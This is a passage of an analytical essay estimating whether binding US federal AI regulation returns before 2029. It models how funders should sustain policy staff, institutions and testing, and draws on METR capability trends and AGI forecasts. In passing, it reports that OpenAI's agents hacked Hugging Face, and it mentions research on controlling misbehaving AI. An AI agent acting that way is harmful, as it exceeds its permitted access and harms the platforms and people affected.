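That makes the situation partly a decision about whether to regulate a new industry for the first time. The United States made a similar decision about the internet in 1996–97, which the count of past turns left out. The recovery rate therefore applies to the duty that Trump revoked, but it is much weaker evidence about the chance of, for example, a licensing system for AI, which the country has never had.

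A low starting point makes a strict recovery easier for supporters of regulation to achieve. Only three of the eight past recoveries were strict, because the old restrictions were often demanding and the new ones fell short. The 2023 order required so little that almost any binding statute would be stronger. If a federal restriction returns and lasts, it could easily count as a strict recovery.

### What the base rate adds

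Nine of the twelve past turns were still in place at the age the AI revocation has now reached. Three of those nine ended before they were four years old, so the formula used for the other estimates gives:

(3 + 1) ÷ (9 + 2) = 36 per cent

The 95 per cent interval is 12 to 65 per cent. The revocation will be four years old when Trump's term ends in January 2029, so this is a starting estimate of the chance that a binding federal restriction returns while he is president.

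Of the three turns that ended in that period, a referendum ended Italy's and a court ended part of George W. Bush's environmental turn. Neither route is open for the revoked AI order. The EPA recovered after 1983 through scandal, investigations and new statutes, which is the only one of the three routes available now. If the other two cases are counted as not recovering, the estimate falls to 2 ÷ 11, or 18 per cent.

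The incidents, the polls and the election all make a return more likely, so this direct evidence is a reason to go above 18 per cent. However, some of the past turns also had crises and elections, and the base rate already reflects their average effect. The evidence should therefore raise the estimate only to the extent that conditions for AI are better than in a typical past case. They are better in Congress, where bills with sponsors from both parties already exist, but worse in the White House.

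About 30 per cent seems reasonable, though this is a judgement, not a calculation, and a serious accident or a change of mind by Trump could quickly make it too low. Trump's opposition is important but not decisive. In five of the eight past recoveries, the same president or prime minister was in office when the restriction was lost and when it came back. Angela Merkel reversed her own policy within days of Fukushima, and Trump signed an AI order less than 17 months after revoking another.

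Without the base rate, the estimate would probably have swung much further in autumn 2026. In September, Trump was calling AI risk a hoax and no bill was near a vote, so a return to federal AI regulation looked remote. After the election, it looked close enough to worry investors. Yet the historical record and the time since the turn to deregulation hardly changed over those two months.

The base rate is a poorer guide to what happens after January 2029. Past turns that lasted four years were much less likely to end in any later year. But the AI order was revoked on the first day of a presidential term, so the earliest a new president could restore it with a signature is exactly four years later. If a Democrat wins the 2028 election, the chance of a return will probably rise sharply just when the historical rate falls.

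## How should spending on policy capacity respond?

If a binding federal restriction on frontier AI has about a 30 per cent chance of returning before January 2029, people who want one face a choice. They can pay lawyers, researchers and testers to stay ready for an opportunity that probably won't come by then, or spend the money elsewhere and risk being unprepared. Opponents of AI rules have to decide whether to pay to stay ready to oppose a restriction, and most of the same arithmetic applies to them.

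### The parts of policy capacity

Policy capacity means the trained people, drafted texts, technical tests, institutions, coalitions and legal skill needed to make and defend rules. The times in this table are rough judgements, and some are based on only one or two examples.

| Part | Time to build | What happens without upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people | One and a half to two years for a newcomer | They take other jobs, or a new majority replaces them |
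| Drafted texts | Weeks to months | They go out of date as the technology changes |
| Technical tests | Months to a year | New models outgrow them, often within a year or so |
| Institutions | One to three years | They can last for decades, but rarely reopen after closing |
| Coalitions | Months to raise money, years to build trust | Donors can leave within a few months |
| Legal skill | Years to train a specialist, weeks to hire one | It fades slowly, because lawyers can practise elsewhere |

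Most of the staffing figures come from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. According to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, applications for the 2026 fellowship closed in August 2025, and placements start the next summer and last six to twelve months. A new fellow therefore finishes a first placement 16 to 24 months after applying. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) puts the 2025 cohort at 27 fellows, the largest until then. It also reports that more than 90 per cent of the people Horizon has placed went on to full-time policy or government jobs, so their training is seldom lost right away.

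Other programmes are of similar size. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had 29 fellows in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Horizon also runs a part-time Career Accelerator. Its second cohort had 45 participants, and Horizon aims for 100 to 150 a year, according to the Mediabistro job advertisement *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*.

Congress still has very few AI specialists. Irwin (2026) reported in October, in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign*, that apparently no House member directly employed anyone who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first such employee. Committees have more experts, but the majority party chooses most of them, and many will therefore be replaced in January 2027. An election can remove this expertise even if every outside funder keeps paying.

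Drafted texts are cheaper and quicker to produce. Moran introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents at the end of June 2026, about a month before OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer then used parts of the bill in the proposal they floated that autumn. But drafted texts go out of date. The reporting duty in the 2023 order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, an exact copy of that rule would miss models it was meant to cover.

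Institutions are the hardest part of policy capacity to replace. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology from the mid-1970s until Congress defunded it in the mid-1990s. Several attempts to revive it have failed, and five House members introduced another bill in late October 2026 (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). The most recent funding request was for $6 million, so cost alone does not explain why the office has not been revived in three decades. Two other congressional agencies took over some of its work, which probably made its return less urgent. William Ruckelshaus could rebuild the EPA much faster after 1983 because the agency still existed.

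Governments can set up testing institutes fairly quickly. In April 2023, Britain announced £100 million for what became its AI Security Institute, which published its first model test results in May 2024. The American equivalent, which the Commerce Department created after the 2023 order, outlived the order, though the department renamed it and changed its mission in June 2025.

California has allowed more time for its new system of outside checks. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse describes two laws that the governor signed in September 2026. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess frontier models by January 2028, and the other requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029. These deadlines are 16 and 28 months after the signing.

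### Where the money is

Private funding for AI safety is growing quickly. These estimates come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
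| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

With four smaller funders included, the total rises from about $540 million to almost $1.8 billion. Some of this money is counted twice because funders also give to each other. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Its own figure for 2025, given in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, is lower, at $351 million for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people).

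None of these totals separates policy work from technical research, but policy training is clearly a small part of them. Longterm Wiki puts a Horizon fellow's stipend at $113,000, so stipends for the 2025 cohort would have cost about $3 million if all 27 fellows had stayed for a full year. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is its own staff time, not money, so a funder that saves money during a closed period is saving the more plentiful resource.

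### A model of waiting

An opening is a period when a government is willing and able to adopt a rule. A simple model gives the value of keeping policy capacity ready for the next one:

value = sum over future years of (chance that the opening comes that year × share of capacity still in place × benefit of rules arriving then)

Suppose the recovery hazard is 15 per cent a year. The chance that the opening comes in the first year is 15 per cent. The chance that it comes in the second is 15 per cent of the remaining 85 per cent, or about 13 per cent, and so on. The chance that it has come at some point is:

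- within three years: 1 − 0.85³ = 39 per cent
- within five years: 1 − 0.85⁵ = 56 per cent
- within ten years: 1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 80 per cent

A rate of 15 per cent a year is close to what the 30 per cent estimate for January 2029 implies. It is probably too low for openings, because the historical record includes only openings that produced a rule, and the bank failures of 2023 created an opening that did not. A constant rate also doesn't account for the possibility that a new president could suddenly change the odds in January 2029.

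If the capacity stays intact and a rule is worth 1 whenever it arrives, the ten-year value is 0.80. If a fifth of the remaining capacity disappears each year, the value falls to 0.46. Neglect therefore reduces the value by more than 40 per cent, even though most of the capacity is still there after two or three years.

The same model can be used to estimate the cost of waiting. Suppose a team costs $2 million a year. If the chance of an opening is 15 per cent a year, the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.15, or 6.7 years, so the team costs about $13 million per opening. If its work makes a lasting rule ten percentage points more likely in each opening, one additional rule costs about $130 million. If the chance of an opening is 5 per cent a year, roughly the rate in past cases after their fourth year, an additional rule costs $400 million. Steady funding is therefore much easier to justify soon after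 a setback than ten years later.

### A two-year build and a two-year opening

The Congress elected in November 2026 will sit from January 2027 to January 2029. If the opportunity to change policy comes during that term, a team that takes two years to build will be ready only if work on it began before the term did.

| Work begins | Team is ready | Time left in that Congress |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | January 2027 | 24 months |
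| January 2026 | January 2028 | 12 months |
| January 2027 | January 2029 | None |

A funder who stopped in January 2025, when the White House revoked the order, and starts again in January 2027 will have a team just as that Congress ends. The money will be wasted for that opening, though the team could still be useful in a later one if, and only if, somebody pays to keep it together.

The delay also matters if nobody knows when the opening will come. In the model, a team that won't be ready for two years, and misses any opening that begins before then, has a ten-year value of 0.53, compared with 0.80 for a team that is ready today.

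One way to shorten the delay is to recruit people who already have relevant experience, as Horizon has started doing with its AI Rapid Response Fellowship. According to Opportunity Desk, the fellowship places them in executive branch offices as soon as possible because the government is short of staff who understand AI and cybersecurity. This approach still depends on someone having trained those people earlier.

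### AI progress during the wait

Thrift rules came back nine years after Congress loosened them, and they applied to much the same kind of business. In 2011, Germany closed reactors whose lives it had extended in 2010. AI systems, however, change much faster than banks or reactors.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon": the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. Over two years that makes:

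24 ÷ 3.6 = 6.7 doublings, and 2^6.7 ≈ 100

If the trend continued, a model that can now do 27-hour tasks would have successors that could do tasks of about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work. A rule could then arrive after the harm it was meant to prevent, or after the systems had changed so much that it no longer fitted them.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than its meaning. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours,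 though both are tenfold increases. An increase in task length therefore can't be taken as a proportional increase in ability, still less in danger.

Models also do worse when their answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

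*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the trend most directly, by comparing it with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, Naam calculates that the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap were constant, AI's progress on ordinary research work would lag the trend by about 18 months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would give governments more time than the trend suggests.

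Other evidence suggests that they have less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Its main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but as weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it.

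### The model under short and long forecasts

Forecasts differ most over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human mental work. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, according to a November report on Digg. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI that can fully automate its own improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028.

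Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives much later dates. It reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the expert's middle estimate for the date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters' middle estimate was 2047.

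The model is run under each forecast on the assumption that a rule is worth its full value if it arrives before AGI and nothing if it arrives afterwards. The survey implies a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 (80 per cent × 25 per cent), or about 1.7 per cent a year. An even chance within two and a half years, the middle of Hassabis's range, is 24 per cent a year. For Legg, the calculation uses his 65 per cent for 2027 and each later year.

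| Forecast | Chance of AGI each year | Value of a team that is ready now | Value of a team that is ready in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | None | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Survey of experts | 1.7% | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Hassabis | 24% | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Legg | 65% | 0.07 | Less than 0.01 |

Under the survey's dates, AI progress hardly changes the case for policy capacity. Under the short forecasts, all capacity is worth less, and capacity that does not exist yet loses the most value. A team ready now is worth about one and a half times as much as a future one under the survey's dates, two and a half times as much under Hassabis's, and more than ten times as much under Legg's. Anyone who expects AGI soon should therefore shift priority from training new people for Washington toward keeping experienced ones.

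The assumption that late rules are worthless is too harsh, since a government might still need rules after AGI arrives. The hazard may also rise as AI improves, because more capable systems cause more visible incidents. If the hazard doubled to 30 per cent, the value of a ready team under Hassabis's forecast would rise from 0.32 to 0.48.

The forecasters are not all predicting the same event. The survey set a harder standard than Legg's, requiring AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. But the panel has underestimated near-term progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. METR reported a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. That result is for software tasks, which are a small part of what the survey means by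 AGI, so it justifies moving the survey's dates somewhat earlier but not discarding them.

### Steady funding or saving

Coefficient Giving comes closest to the view that funders should maintain capacity through closed periods. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance stayed open until late January 2026, a year after the federal order ended and a month after the White House turned against state laws. It has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. It argues that money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years because they need time to hire and plan, which corresponds to the build delay in the model.

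The outlook in Washington changed within two months in late 2026. That is too little time to train anyone, but Moran's bill already existed and other legislators could borrow from it. The speed of the change weakens the best objection to preparing early, which is that waiting is expensive and that people preparing for a law nobody will pass could be doing something more useful. The objection would be strong if Washington were likely to stay closed to legislation for a decade.

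Saving money until a law becomes possible works for the parts of policy capacity that funders can buy quickly, but not for people and institutions, which take too long to build. Few AI safety funders openly advocate saving, though the reasoning behind it is respectable: a funder could invest the money and avoid paying for a wait that averages almost seven years. Funders can hold back money for advertising, court cases and election campaigns until they need it. In the weeks before the November election, for example, Public First, a campaign group that Anthropic backs, gave $3 million to a fund supporting one Californian candidate (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

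The prospect of more money later is another argument against saving. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* estimates that the AI boom could bring $50 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropy for all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next wave of safety funding to two companies' IPOs, and Anthropic has since completed one. If donors will have plenty of money in 2029 but too few organisations able to use it, a dollar spent on building those organisations now is worth more than a dollar saved. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, gives much the same reason for speeding up grants in global health.

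The new money may also fail to appear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person who commented on a draft mentioned an estimate of 10 per cent and would have guessed higher. Many of the main donors hold much of their wealth in AI, so their savings would shrink too. Another commenter thought this might not matter, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. In the model, however, policy capacity would be worth more if AI progress slowed, because the long forecasts would then be the better guide. A ready team would be worth 0.75 instead of 0.32. Donors' savings would therefore shrink in the case where policy capacity had the most time to be useful. A funder who saves should at least keep the reserve out of AI shares.

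### Defending the rules that already exist

Some campaigners prioritize existing rules. Hashim and Irwin report that the Guardrails Alliance, a campaign fund that favours AI safety rules, had spent $1.2 million by mid-October against candidates supported by Leading the Future. Leading the Future, an industry-backed fund, had wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws without setting an equivalent federal standard.

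Defending a working rule, unlike passing a new law, doesn't depend on a political opening. Suppose a preemption bill has a 20 per cent chance of passing this year and a campaign can halve it. The campaign adds ten percentage points to the rule's chance of surviving. Suppose also that a team preparing for a new federal law has a 15 per cent chance of an opening this year, and its work would raise the law's chance of passing by ten points if one came. That work adds only 1.5 points this year and about eight over ten years. Defence is the better investment unless the new law would be considerably more valuable than the existing rule. A successful defence also tends to last, because policies that survive their early years often stay in force for decades.

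But a campaign that rejects all preemption could block a new federal law that might well be more valuable than the light duties in the state laws.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the immediate danger to state laws has shrunk. The fund Leading the Future received no donations in the third quarter, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, one of its founding donors, withdrew a planned $25 million after protests from the company's staff. Hashim and Irwin, who are openly critical of the fund, now consider preemption without a federal standard untenable. Further campaigning against that kind of preemption would therefore achieve less. But the fund still had more than $20 million, and the three-year preemption in the FRONTIER Act needs a different kind of defence, by people who can judge which state protections are worth trading away.

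### States and other countries

Spreading the work across several governments raises the chance that at least one will have an opening for policy change in a given year. If five governments each had an independent 15 per cent chance, the chance of at least one opening would be 56 per cent. The true figure is lower because the same incidents and lobbying by the same companies affect all of them.

Horizon is expanding to state-level fellowships, starting with Texas, according to Longterm Wiki. LaCasse reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, set out a plan in September 2026 to support state laws and global standards in addition to lobbying Congress for mandatory safety requirements. California's two new laws are the best evidence for working at the state level, because they passed while Congress was still negotiating.

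State laws have two weaknesses as a substitute for federal ones. Congress could override several of them with a single vote, and some will start late. California's register of auditors is not due until January 2029, and Legg thinks minimal AGI will more likely than not arrive before then.

Supporters in Europe don't need to wait for an opening, because the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are in force and the AI Office lacks people to apply them. The first term in the model is already close to 100 per cent there. Training specialists for that office, or for the Californian bodies that will assess AI models, could be a better use of money than training more people for a federal regulator that does not exist.

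### Technical safety research

A funder who believes the short forecasts might give up on new rules and fund technical safety research, which is useful whether or not a government acts. Coefficient Giving still funds policy work, but its largest recent grants are technical. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on detecting and controlling AI systems that misbehave. On Hassabis's forecast, a ready policy team has only about a one in three chance of getting an opening before AGI, so policy compares much less favourably with research than it does under the survey's dates.

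But new research organisations take time to build too, and if AGI arrived within a year or two, a laboratory founded today would barely have started. Developers also have to adopt what the researchers find. Without a legal duty to do so, a company under pressure from competitors can decide that a safety method costs too much.

Even establishing the facts may require legal powers. METR could examine Anthropic's work only with the company's agreement, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but outsiders still cannot check the reasoning behind one of the most important estimates of 2026. A regulator with the power to demand such evidence could check it without giving it to competitors.

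Some spending belongs to both categories. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and any law that requires audits of frontier models will depend on tests like METR's. Testers have work to do while Washington is closed to new regulation, and enforcing a new law would require them immediately. A funder who can't decide between the short and long forecasts has good reason to pay for testing first.
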